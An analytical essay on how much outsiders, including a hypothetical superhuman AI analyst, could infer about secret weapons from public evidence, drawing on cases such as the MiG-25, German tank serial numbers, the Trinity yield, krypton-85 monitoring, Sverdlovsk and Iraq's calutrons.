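In the *Progressive* case the government claimed the right to classify public information that became dangerous when somebody compiled it. Officials call this classification by compilation. A 2009 presidential order lets American agencies classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals a relationship that the separate items do not.

The law goes further for nuclear weapons. The historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data (2015), explains that the Atomic Energy Act treats information about them as "born secret", even when a private citizen produces it without government help. This is why Livermore gave security clearances to physicists whose task was to read public literature. When the Department of Energy released the physicists' report, it blacked out the bibliography, although the publications listed were unclassified.

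A reading list can be valuable. It takes about 205 bits to specify which 20 reports matter in a library of 10,000, and anybody who has the list can skip the search. If the compiler knew only public sources, the list just makes the library's information usable. But if the compiler knew the secret, the choice of reports can itself be a leak, because it reflects knowledge of which reports lead nowhere.

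Kenneth Ford, who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, later wrote a history of the project, and the Department of Energy asked him for extensive changes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015), the department did not try to compel him or block the book. Even if every fact in such a book is already public, readers learn something from which published stories an insider repeats.

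An AI system that can read all the open literature can compile the relevant facts itself. Classifying a compilation of unclassified facts would then give little protection against a state with such a system, except where the compiler is an insider. It would still help against terrorists or small states without one.

### The fighter that was an interceptor

Nuclear designs remain largely secret, so the clearest comparisons between what analysts inferred and what was true come from aircraft. In July 1967 the Soviet Union showed its new MiG-25 in public near Moscow. Western analysts studied the photographs and saw two huge engines and a large wing. A large wing usually means an agile aircraft, because the tightest turn its lift allows is

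$$n = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2 S\, C_L}{W}$$

At a given speed and air density, the force of the hardest turn an aircraft can make, in multiples of gravity, is proportional to its wing area and its lift coefficient, which measures how much lift the wing's shape can produce, and inversely proportional to its weight. An analyst can measure the wing area from a good photograph, and aerodynamics limits the lift coefficient, but a photograph doesn't show the weight. If an aircraft weighs 35 tonnes and analysts assume 25, they will overestimate the force of its hardest turn by 40 percent. Many in the West made this kind of error with the MiG-25 and concluded that it was a formidable dogfighter, and their alarm influenced the design of the American F-15.

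On 6 September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, defected by landing his MiG-25 at Hakodate in Japan. American and Japanese specialists took it apart and found that it was very heavy, made mostly of steel, and had a short range. Its electronics relied largely on vacuum tubes. Its structure could withstand turns of about 4.5 times gravity, compared with more than 7 for the F-15. The MiG-25 was an interceptor, built to climb fast and chase high-flying aircraft in a roughly straight line. It needed its large wing to support its weight in thin air.

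Physics let the analysts narrow down what the aircraft was made of. At 2.8 times the speed of sound, air brought to rest against an aircraft's nose heats to about 280 °C, which is too hot for ordinary aluminium alloys. That leaves mainly titanium, which would have made the aircraft light, and steel, which made it heavy. The designers chose steel, largely because their factories could weld it more reliably. Air-show photographs could not reveal this choice, because painted steel looks the same as painted titanium, and general knowledge suggested titanium, since the Soviet Union was one of the world's largest producers of it.

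Even with a direct measurement of performance, analysts could easily mistake what one aircraft had done once for what the type could do routinely. In the early 1970s, radar operators tracked a MiG-25 over the Middle East at about 3.2 times the speed of sound. The measurement was apparently right, but the flight reportedly ruined the engines, and pilots normally had to stay well below that speed.

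A better analyst would have taken the interceptor hypothesis more seriously, because the Soviet Union clearly needed an interceptor to counter fast, high-flying American bombers and reconnaissance aircraft. But in the dispute over the SS-8, arguing from what Moscow supposedly needed had favoured the wrong missile. Such a clue should move the odds somewhat, but it could not have established what the MiG-25 weighed.

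### The wrong stealth aircraft

In 1986 the American model company Testor sold a plastic kit of the "F-19", its guess at the secret radar-evading aircraft that the United States was known to be developing. The number filled a gap between the F-18 and the F-20, and the model had a smooth, rounded body. In November 1988 the Air Force published a photograph of the real aircraft, which was called the F-117 and had a body made of flat panels set at odd angles.

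The kit's shape was reasonable. An aircraft that is hard to detect must avoid reflecting radar waves back to their source, and both smooth curves and carefully angled flat surfaces can do this. The B-2 bomber, which the US Air Force unveiled the same month, uses curves.

Lockheed chose flat panels for the F-117 largely because its 1970s computers could calculate radar reflections from flat surfaces but not from complicated curved ones. Some of the mathematics came from a 1962 open publication by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev. Soviet analysts therefore had access to the theory behind the aircraft, but the theory allowed more than one shape.

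A toy company's guess is weak evidence of what an intelligence service could have managed. The case is useful because the reason Lockheed chose flat panels is known. An analyst who considered only physics might have expected curves, which are better for flying. One who also considered what Lockheed could compute in 1975 would have thought flat panels much more likely. Designers' choices depend partly on their tools, factories and habits, so a superhuman analyst who knew these in detail could narrow the possibilities further than physics alone does. But much of that knowledge is hidden, and the titanium example shows that the public part can mislead.

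### What perfect physics could answer

Suppose that an analyst knew physics perfectly and could simulate any machine, but had only photographs and open publications about the adversary.

A superhuman analyst could usually determine whether a fully specified design would work, and might do so even for weapons that human designers have to test. In a March 1954 test, the bomb's designers expected a yield of five or six megatons and got fifteen, because their measurements had missed an important reaction. According to Newhard, another bomb in the same series yielded about three times what its designers had predicted. Given the blueprints, an analyst with perfect knowledge of physics could have predicted these yields more accurately than the designers did.

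Without the blueprints, a superhuman analyst would have to infer which design the adversary chose, and would usually end up with a shortlist. For example, a weapon with ten hidden features, each of which could take four forms, would have about a million possible designs, or 20 bits of uncertainty. If physics and photographs ruled out all but 64 designs, they would supply 14 of the 20 bits. But if those 64 were equally likely, the analyst would have only a one in 64 chance of naming the right one. People who disagree about how much such an analyst could infer could therefore both cite this result as support.

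An analyst can sometimes put limits on a weapon's performance without knowing its exact design. If the analyst had narrowed the possibilities to 64 designs, all with a range under 1,000 km, they could be sure the weapon's range was under 1,000 km. Physics often sets such limits too. For example, the size of a visible hull limits how much fuel it can hold.

Actual performance is harder to infer, because it depends on weight, materials, workmanship and maintenance, most of which photographs do not show. The MiG-25's outline could have belonged to either a dogfighter or an interceptor. Telemetry can reveal more than photographs. For example, Brandwein's colleagues could work out a missile's proportions from its acceleration.

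### A blind test on retired weapons

Researchers could measure how long the shortlists are by testing engineers and AI systems on perhaps a hundred retired aircraft, missiles and ships whose manuals are now public. For each one, participants would see only the photographs and publications available at a chosen date, such as the end of 1967 for the MiG-25. They would answer the three questions separately, first judging which of several proposed designs could work, some of which would have a concealed flaw, then assigning probabilities to the workable ones, and finally giving ranges for weight, speed and distance. Researchers would check the answers against the manuals.

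Researchers would need to test language models on obscure weapon types and cancelled prototypes, so that the models could not answer from memory. Nuclear weapons would be harder to include, because only people with security clearances could mark the answers.

Several engineering teams could also help separate missing evidence from poor analysis by each designing an aircraft that matched the photographs and that the adversary's factories could have built. If one team's aircraft weighed 25 tonnes and another's 35, and no other evidence favoured either weight, then no analyst could have determined the weight from the evidence. If every team's aircraft weighed about 35 tonnes but the original analysts had estimated 25, then they had enough evidence to find the correct weight and missed it.

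## Production, stockpiles and test yields

Making thousands of weapons is harder to hide than a blueprint. Factories stamp numbers on their products, chemical plants release gases, and underground nuclear tests shake instruments on other continents. These traces grow with the quantity an analyst wants to estimate, so the analyst mainly needs a conversion factor, such as how much plutonium corresponds to a given amount of gas. Historical estimates were good when someone knew the factor. They failed, or started long arguments, when very different factors fit the same trace.

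### Counting tanks

Early in 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London had little idea how much German factories were producing. According to Ruggles and Brodie's *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947), reports from spies and prisoners could support any output figure for any plant, so analysts chose whatever figure seemed reasonable. The division then began to study the markings on captured equipment, first on tyres and later on tanks.

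Suppose a factory numbers its tanks from 1 to N, and an army captures k of them at random, the highest of which has the number m. The captured numbers split the other N − k into k + 1 gaps, counting the one below the lowest captured number and the one above the highest. All the gaps have the same average size, (N − k)/(k + 1), so on average the highest captured number falls short of N by that amount:

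$$\text{average } m = N - \frac{N-k}{k+1} = \frac{k(N+1)}{k+1}$$

Putting the observed m in place of its average and solving for N gives the estimate

$$\hat{N} = m + \frac{m}{k} - 1$$

If the army has captured four tanks and the highest serial number is 60, a rough estimate of the total is 60 + 60/4 − 1 = 74. If the factory had made 125 tanks, four random captures would all be numbered 60 or lower about 5 percent of the time, so an analyst can be fairly sure only that the total is between 60 and 125.

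A superhuman analyst could not infer more from the same four numbers. For any given total, every possible set of four is equally likely, so once the analyst knows the highest number, the other three do not help estimate the total. Only background knowledge, such as the size of the factory, could narrow the range.

The wartime results were much better than those of other methods. Ruggles and Brodie compare the serial-number estimates of monthly tank production with the combined view of American and British intelligence in August 1942, and with the records of the German armaments ministry:

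| Month | German records | Serial-number estimate | Conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The conventional estimates were four to eight times too high. The least accurate serial-number estimate was 39 percent too high, and the other two were within 10 percent of the true numbers.

Most of the skill went into working out how the Germans numbered tanks and gearboxes. Tank makers used separate bands of numbers and started each new model at a new hundred, which left unused numbers at the end of many blocks. The analysts noticed this because fewer captured tanks than expected had high final digits. Among Mark II tanks, 42 percent of the numbers fell in the lowest quarter of a block and only 10 percent in the highest. Gearboxes were easier because their numbers ran in one or two unbroken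 series.

Shortly before the Normandy landings, rumours reached army intelligence that Germany was building large numbers of its Mark V tank, the Panther. The analysts had two captured Panthers, each with 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and every tyre carried the number of the mould it was made in. One maker's mould numbers on the newer tank went up to 77 in a sample of about 20, so the analysts estimated that it had about 80 moulds, which is also what the formula gives. British manufacturers told them how many tyres a mould could turn out. After allowing for spares, the analysts estimated that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944. The true figure was 276. Luck probably helped, because the calculation assumed that the moulds were working at full capacity.

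The method failed when the number of numbered parts did not match the number of finished weapons. In June and July 1944 Germany probably assembled no more than 6,000 V-1 flying bombs, but the analysts estimated 18,000. Factories had kept making numbered components while a shortage of sheet metal held up assembly. The analysts knew their estimate didn't fit the rate at which bombs were arriving. A better analyst might have widened the estimate's range because of this conflict, but the component numbers contained no sign of the shortage.

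The estimates for assault guns, which had a gun mounted on a tank chassis, failed in a different way. They were 71 percent too low for 1942 and 62 percent too low for 1943 because collectors in the field had neglected these vehicles. One collector had a reputation for being "Panther-happy". The analysts could have corrected this error with evidence they already had. Another set of estimates, made at the same time from markings on the guns themselves, reflected the true level of production, but the analysts did not adopt it.

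### The yield in a photograph

Physicists express the energy, or yield, of a nuclear explosion in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT. The first nuclear test, Trinity, was in New Mexico in July 1945, and two years later the US Atomic Energy Commission released photographs of it marked with times and a length scale.

In the first fraction of a second, the radius R of the fireball depends on the energy E, the time t since detonation and the density ρ of the surrounding air. The only way to combine density, radius and time into an energy is to multiply the density by the fifth power of the radius and divide by the square of the time:

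$$E = K\,\frac{\rho R^5}{t^2}$$

K is a pure number close to 1. The usual classroom version of the calculation takes a radius of 140 metres at 0.025 seconds. With an air density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and K equal to 1, the energy is

$$E \approx \frac{1.2 \times 140^5}{0.025^2} \approx 1.0 \times 10^{14} \text{ joules} \approx 25 \text{ kilotons}$$

The official figure has long been 21 kilotons. In *The formation of a blast wave by a very intense explosion*, G. I. Taylor, the physicist who made the method famous, measured a radius of 130 metres at that moment, not 140, which gives 17 kilotons by the same arithmetic. Because the formula uses the fifth power of the radius, reading the radius 8 percent too large makes the calculated yield 45 percent too large.

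Díaz (2020) points out in *Explosion analysis from images* that a single photograph also cannot show that the formula applies to the explosion. Taylor measured 25 photographs and found that $R^5/t^2$ stayed nearly constant while the radius grew from 20 to 185 metres, as his theory had predicted before the test.

That left K, which depends on how air stores heat at thousands of degrees. Physicists describe this with a number called the ratio of specific heats, which is 1.4 for ordinary air. From the photographs, Taylor calculated a yield of 34 kilotons for a ratio of 1.2, 22.9 for 1.3, 16.8 for 1.4 and 9.5 for 1.67. He thought 16.8 was the most likely, because he believed that two effects on very hot air roughly cancelled each other. He also noted that this figure left out any energy that had escaped the fireball as radiation.

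An analyst who could calculate exactly how hot air behaves would know K and could estimate the energy from these photographs much more accurately than Taylor could in 1950. The remaining error would come mostly from measuring the radius, where a 2 percent error produces an error of about 10 percent in the energy.

Writers disagree about whether Taylor revealed a secret. *On the Symmetry of Blast Waves* (2021) describes the Trinity yield as still closely guarded when he published. Díaz says it was already public, and that Taylor had been a consultant to the bomb project and an invited guest at the test. The government had at least disclosed the approximate scale in August 1945, when President Truman announced that the Hiroshima bomb had more power than 20,000 tons of TNT. Taylor's result shows that the yield could be estimated from the photographs, but it did not test whether an outsider with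 no prior knowledge could have made the estimate.

Debris from the explosion contains another record of the yield. The fireball melted desert sand into a glass called trinitite, which trapped both unburned plutonium and the products of plutonium atoms that had split, or fissioned. If F is the number of atoms that fissioned and P the number that did not, the fraction of the plutonium that burned is

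$$\frac{F}{P+F}$$

Multiplying this fraction by the known mass of plutonium gives the energy the plutonium released. Chemists at Los Alamos did this in 1945 and got about 18 kilotons, but their samples disagreed by about 20 percent. Within months most of the useful fission products had decayed, so later scientists could only reinterpret the 1945 measurements.

Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, found a way round this. Radioactive zirconium from the explosion had turned into stable molybdenum inside the glass, which changed the natural mixture of molybdenum isotopes by a few hundredths of a percent, enough for modern instruments to detect. From 13 pieces of trinitite they calculated a yield of 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2. The evidence had been in the glass since 1945, but no analyst, however intelligent, could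 have found it from the old laboratory notebooks alone.

Outsiders with less equipment can still make a rough estimate of a test's yield. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, bought four pieces of trinitite from a mineral dealer and compared the radioactive caesium in them with the plutonium. They estimated a yield of 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons, which they attribute to the plutonium core alone because fissions in the surrounding uranium shell produce very little of the caesium they measured. An earlier study had put the core's share at about 14.5 of the 21 kilotons, just outside their error range. Selby and colleagues object to using caesium because it does not behave like plutonium as the fireball cools, and Norman and colleagues agree that treating the two alike must have lowered their estimate.

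### Plutonium in the air

A state that makes plutonium for weapons has to split uranium-235 in a reactor. For each kilogram that splits, about 0.9 kilograms of plutonium forms in the fuel. The splitting also produces krypton-85, a radioactive gas that stays in the fuel until a chemical plant dissolves the fuel to extract the plutonium, and then escapes. Krypton-85 reacts with almost nothing and has a half-life of about 11 years, so it builds up in the atmosphere and spreads almost evenly around the world. A laboratory in West Germany could therefore sample local air and measure krypton-85 that came partly from Soviet plutonium production.

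About 6 percent of the krypton-85 in the air decays each year. If A is the amount in the atmosphere, the whole world's release in a year is

$$\text{release} = \text{increase in } A + 0.06\,A$$

Scientific American's *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons* (1985) used this kind of accounting to estimate Soviet production. It subtracted the krypton-85 released by weapon tests and by plants outside the Soviet Union from the total, and attributed the rest to the Soviet Union. By this method, the Soviet Union had released about as much krypton-85 as the United States by the end of 1984. If most of the Soviet krypton came from making plutonium for weapons, as in the United States, the two countries' stockpiles were roughly equal. The article calculated the American stockpile, about 100 tonnes, from the reactor heat output that the government had published.

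The subtraction magnifies small errors. If a quarter of the world's krypton came from the Soviet Union, overestimating everyone else's releases by 5 percent would make the Soviet figure 15 percent too low. An analyst also cannot tell from the gas whether plutonium went into bombs or stayed in storage. *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals* (von Hippel, Albright and Levi, 1986) therefore gives its Soviet figure only as a rough upper bound.

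After the Cold War, Russian researchers used reactor histories to estimate that their country had made about 145 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. Some of that was made after 1984, so a foreign estimate of about 100 tonnes for Soviet production was at most about a third too low, which was good for a measurement made from another country.

Plutonium production also left traces in water, because in its early years the Soviet plant near Chelyabinsk poured radioactive waste into the Techa river. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* calculates that producing a gram of plutonium also produces 3.3 curies of strontium-90 and 3.6 of caesium-137. Through 1951 the plant discharged about 300,000 curies of each, which implies about 80 to 90 kilograms of plutonium. The report rounds this to 100 and finds it consistent with the plant's reactor data. But the discharge figures became available only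 decades later, so in 1951 an intelligence service would have needed samples from the river.

With only the 1985 measurements, a better analyst could have reduced the error in the subtraction by working out more exactly how much krypton every American, French and British plant had released. Separating bomb material from the rest would have required other evidence. The method has since become harder to use because commercial plants that process reactor fuel have added so much krypton to the air. Glaser, Walker and Schoeppner (2015) warn in *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85* that this background may hide the emissions of a small secret plant.

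### Uranium and warheads

The other material for nuclear bombs is enriched uranium, in which the share of uranium-235 has been raised from 0.7 percent to about 90 percent. According to Scientific American, there were "no clues" in public information to how much of it the Soviet Union had. A year later, von Hippel and colleagues still could not estimate the amount.

American officials published enough for von Hippel and colleagues to estimate how much enriched uranium the United States had for weapons, but the Soviet Union published nothing comparable. The US government reported how much enrichment work its plants did each year. Von Hippel and colleagues then subtracted the uranium that went elsewhere, including the fuel for nuclear submarines. They estimated these other uses partly from an admiral's testimony to Congress about how many reactor cores the navy had bought.

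In 1993 the Russian atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked at about 45,000 warheads in 1986 and that the country had about 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Western estimates had put the peak at about 33,000 warheads and the uranium at about 500 tonnes. Nobody outside Russia has been able to check Mikhailov's figures, and later independent estimates of the peak are closer to 40,000 warheads. Even so, the Western uranium estimate seems to have been less than half the true amount.

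Enrichment leaves much less evidence than plutonium production because it only sorts atoms that were already in the ore, without splitting them, so it makes no krypton. Its most visible trace is the electricity it uses, which depends on the method. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and needs very roughly 50 megawatts for a year to make one tonne of weapon-grade uranium. Gas centrifuges, which spin the gas at high speed, need only two or three megawatts for the same output. An analyst who saw power lines for 50 megawatts could not tell from them whether the plant made 1 tonne a year or 20.

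The Soviet Union began replacing diffusion with centrifuges in the 1960s and kept the change secret for decades. Western analysts had reason to consider that possibility. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had developed centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, returned to the West in 1956 and described his work to American officials. A better analyst would have kept the centrifuge hypothesis open and reported a range wide enough to include 1,200 tonnes. Narrowing that range would have required evidence about the machines inside the buildings.

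Warheads were similarly hard to count because a finished warhead emits almost nothing that instruments can detect from more than a short distance. Analysts could count missile silos and submarines, but not the shells, mines and short-range weapons in guarded depots. The plutonium estimate did not settle the number either, since 100 tonnes would make 25,000 warheads at four kilograms each, or 40,000 at two and a half. Designers can also replace some of the plutonium with uranium, and nobody knew how much uranium there was.

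### One magnitude, two yields

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side could check the other's tests with seismometers in other countries. Seismologists convert the strength of the seismic waves into a magnitude, then convert the magnitude into a yield. An increase of one unit in magnitude means the waves are ten times as large.

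The American relation came from tests in Nevada, whose yields the government knew. For explosions in firm rock there, a widely used version is

$$m = 3.92 + 0.81 \log_{10} Y$$

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. For the main Soviet testing area, Shagan River at the Semipalatinsk site in Kazakhstan, seismologists later published

$$m = 4.45 + 0.75 \log_{10} Y$$

For a test of magnitude 6.05, the Nevada relation gives a yield of about 430 kilotons, which would be a gross violation of the treaty, while the Kazakh relation gives about 140, which would be legal. An analyst cannot determine the yield from the magnitude without knowing how the ground at the test site affects the seismic signal.

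A 150-kiloton test registers about magnitude 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Shagan River in Kazakhstan, mainly because of the rock deep under the two sites. The upper mantle under Nevada is hot and partly absorbs the seismic waves. Under Kazakhstan it is old, cold and rigid, and the waves pass through with little loss.

American agencies knew that the two sites differed and corrected for it, but disagreed about the size of the correction. Each tenth of a magnitude unit changes the estimated yield by about a third, so the choice of correction determined whether the Soviet Union appeared to be cheating. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations of the limit. Many academic seismologists thought the administration's correction was too small.

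Seismologists had evidence for lower Soviet yields that did not depend on access to the Soviet test site. One source was long surface waves, which are much less sensitive to the hot rock under Nevada. An 80-kiloton American test in the Aleutian Islands in 1965 had also produced a distinctly larger magnitude than the same yield would have in Nevada, so seismologists could not assume that the Nevada relation between magnitude and yield held elsewhere. Finally, the magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests after 1976 clustered near 6.1. A state that kept to the 150-kiloton limit would produce such a cluster at whatever magnitude corresponded to that yield, while a state that ignored the limit would have no obvious reason to stop at 430 kilotons, the yield that the Nevada relation implied.

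A better analyst could therefore have shown, without any new measurement, that most of the alleged violations were probably legal tests, as several seismologists did. No analyst could have used magnitudes to tell 140 kilotons from 160, because the measurements vary too much. An error of 0.05 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by 17 percent.

The 1974 treaty already contained a remedy. Once both countries had ratified it, they would tell each other the exact yields of two past tests from each testing area. But the United States had not ratified it, so the exchange never took place.

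In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to measure one of each other's nuclear tests on site, in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a test on 17 August, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September. The American team lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb's shaft. The shock wave from the explosion crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface recorded how quickly it shortened. This gave the shock wave's distance at each moment, the same information Taylor had taken from the Trinity photographs. Rock samples from the site supplied the properties of the ground.

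The Soviet test at Shagan River reportedly had a yield of about 115 kilotons, and distant stations recorded a magnitude of about 6.0. The Kazakh relation predicts 6.0 for that yield, while the Nevada relation would have given about 370 kilotons for the same magnitude. This was the first Soviet test whose yield American scientists had measured themselves, so the United States could now match a known yield to a magnitude at that site.

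One test calibrates yield estimates only for explosions near it. Seismologists found that explosions of equal yield in different parts of the Shagan River area can differ by about 0.1 in magnitude, which changes the yield estimate by about a third. In June 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty that let each side measure the other's tests on site if their planned yield was above 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last test.

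## Programmes hidden entirely

When a state hides a whole programme, its rivals don't know whether there is anything to find, and much of their evidence is that expected signs have not turned up. Analysts who estimated Soviet plutonium or German tank output, by contrast, knew the factories existed and argued about how much they made.

### The papers that stopped

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a Red Army lieutenant, got hold of some recent foreign scientific journals and found that articles on nuclear topics had vanished. He knew what the journals ought to contain because two years earlier he had helped to discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. According to Scientific Russia's anniversary note *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and he wrote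 to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb. In 1943, after spies had confirmed the Western work, the army recalled him from the front.

The absence of fission papers was evidence of secrecy because physicists would otherwise have published. In 1939 they had produced about a hundred papers on fission. If the war had merely drawn most of them into other work and cut the flow to one paper a month, six months without any would happen by chance about one time in 400. Such a gap would be almost certain under a policy of secrecy, so the likelihood ratio is about 400, and an analyst who initially gave such a policy a 5 percent chance would raise that to about 95 percent.

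Flyorov's evidence, the absence of fission papers from journals, pointed more strongly to secrecy than to a bomb. American physicists began voluntarily withholding papers in 1940, when their government was spending very little on the subject, so a country that was only being cautious would have left the same gap. Nothing in the journals indicated the project's size, sites or designs.

Whether the West was hiding work on fission was an analysis-limited question given Flyorov's evidence, since any physicist with access to the same journals could have noticed the missing articles. But Stalin didn't depend on Flyorov, because Soviet spies had obtained a British report on a uranium bomb in 1941. The archive note on a letter by Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, gives both intelligence reports and pressure from scientists as Stalin's reasons for starting a small programme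 in late 1942 or early 1943. People also remember Flyorov because he was right. Nobody collects the letters of officers who drew the wrong conclusion from a missing article, so his success doesn't show how reliable such inferences are.

### How much silence is worth

Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a secret programme, which is odds of 1 to 9. A real programme would have a 70 percent chance of leaving a trace that they would have seen by now, and they have seen none. A real programme goes unseen 30 percent of the time, and a country without one leaves no trace at all, so the likelihood ratio of the silence is 0.3:

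$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.3}{1} = \frac{1}{30}$$

The probability that the programme exists falls from 10 percent to about 3. If a real programme had only a 10 percent chance of leaving a visible trace, the same absence of evidence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.9, and the probability would fall only to 9 percent. Analysts who cite the absence of evidence therefore need to estimate how likely they were to see a trace if the programme existed.

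The same numbers show that an analyst cannot count every outcome as confirmation. Before looking, the analysts have a 7 percent chance of finding a trace, which would make them certain, and a 93 percent chance of finding nothing, which would leave them at 3.2 percent. The average of the two results is

$$0.07 \times 100\% + 0.93 \times 3.2\% \approx 10\%$$

which is where they started. If finding a trace would raise the probability, then finding nothing has to lower it.

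### An epidemic in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak began in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. American agencies had long suspected that Compound 19, a military site in the city, did research on biological weapons. The Soviet Union had signed a 1972 convention that banned such weapons.

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reproduces the documents that show how American opinion changed. In October 1979 the CIA had only rumours from Soviet émigrés, which it thought insufficient. When fuller accounts appeared in early 1980, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring and found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. That evidence had been in the files for most of a year. A machine that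 read everything might have noticed it in May 1979, although trucks and roadblocks would also fit a chemical spill or a radiation accident.

In the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (March 1980), most agencies saw a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active weapons programme at the site, partly because Moscow usually announced epidemics but had kept quiet about this one. This resembles Flyorov's inference but is weaker, because a government might also hush up an embarrassing failure of food inspection. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but saw too little evidence of current production.

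The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had consulted, doubted the American account for most of the 1980s and called the Soviet one plausible. One difficulty with the American account was that people kept dying for nearly two months, while experts believed that inhaled anthrax killed within days. American analysts therefore supposed that some victims had inhaled spores and others had later eaten infected cattle. Studies from the 1950s had shown that inhaled anthrax could take weeks to cause illness, but specialists overlooked them until the 1990s. An analyst who knew of those studies could have resolved the difficulty in 1980.

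Investigators could prove the cause only with new evidence. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the local party chief, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson's team then visited the city. Autopsy slides showed that victims had inhaled the spores. Interviews and records showed that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. An American intelligence report of March 1980 had already noted that many of the casualties worked at a ceramics factory next to the base. Experts still disagree about whether the compound released less than a gram or several kilograms.

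The question of whether Compound 19 had caused the outbreak was mostly analysis-limited, and American agencies answered it correctly within a year, but the scale of the Soviet programme was collection-limited. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes how Moscow hid a huge research organisation, Biopreparat, behind a civilian cover story. Western governments learned its scope only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. The Reagan administration's accusations had understated the problem. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. A tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, so a satellite photograph of a pharmaceutical plant would have had a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence of a weapons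 programme.

### The magnets nobody looked for

In November 1990, American agencies judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War, inspectors found one with an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the 2003 war, cites an assessment that Iraq could have made its first weapon by 1993, two years earlier than expected. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list just before the bombing began, and inspectors eventually uncovered more than twenty.

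Iraq's most advanced method of enriching uranium used calutrons, machines that send a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 ions bend slightly more and land in a separate collector. The United States had enriched uranium this way for its first bombs, then stopped because the method was slow and wasteful. According to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), American analysts therefore discounted calutrons and expected Iraq to use centrifuges.

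The UN inspectors Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, call this a major intelligence error, one that independent experts and the UN's nuclear inspectorate also made. Iraq had plenty of cheap hydroelectric power, much of it unused. Unclassified publications had described the early American machines, and Iraqi engineers had used modern electronics to keep their own versions running more of the time.

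The physical traces were ambiguous. The calutrons' large iron cores came from European foundries in a rough form that Iraq had specified to avoid suspicion, and Iraqi workshops finished them. Research laboratories could buy the other materials and components freely. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities Iraq bought should have worried anyone. During the war, analysts identified the main plant, at Tarmiya, but thought it might make centrifuges or missiles. It had no visible air defences or rows of fences, and its main power line ran underground. An American pilot diverted from another mission hit it with a few rockets, after which hundreds of Iraqis rushed to carry equipment out. The Americans learned about the calutron project only from a defector, an electrical engineer, and confirmed what the building was for only by inspecting it on the ground.

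A better analyst could not have worked out Tarmiya's purpose from photographs alone, but the failure to consider calutrons was a failure of analysis. Anyone who listed the known enrichment methods and asked which would suit a country with spare electricity and poor access to controlled parts should have kept calutrons on the list. Analysts lacked the evidence to judge the project's scale until the defector spoke.

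The omission also explains why the silence before the war misled people. Suppose analysts make four independent searches of the country with a 10 percent chance of a programme, and each search has a 70 percent chance of finding a real one. If all four fail, the probability falls below one in a thousand. But suppose there is one chance in five that a real programme would use a method that none of the searches could detect. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.2, however many searches the analysts make, so the probability cannot fall below about 2 percent. An analyst who forgets the undetectable method will be far too confident that no programme exists.

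### Weapons that were not there

The surprise of 1991 affected how analysts judged Iraq for the next decade. According to the Iraq Inquiry, British assessments afterwards tended towards the worst case. In October 2002 most American agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. According to their joint estimate, it also had biological weapons and probably up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the invasion, search teams found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and no substantial stocks of biological or chemical weapons.

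The nuclear judgment rested mainly on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy in 2001. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear expertise, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be rocket bodies. The tubes matched the dimensions and material of those used in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The question of what the tubes were for was therefore analysis-limited, since the evidence pointed to rockets and some of the government's own experts had said so.

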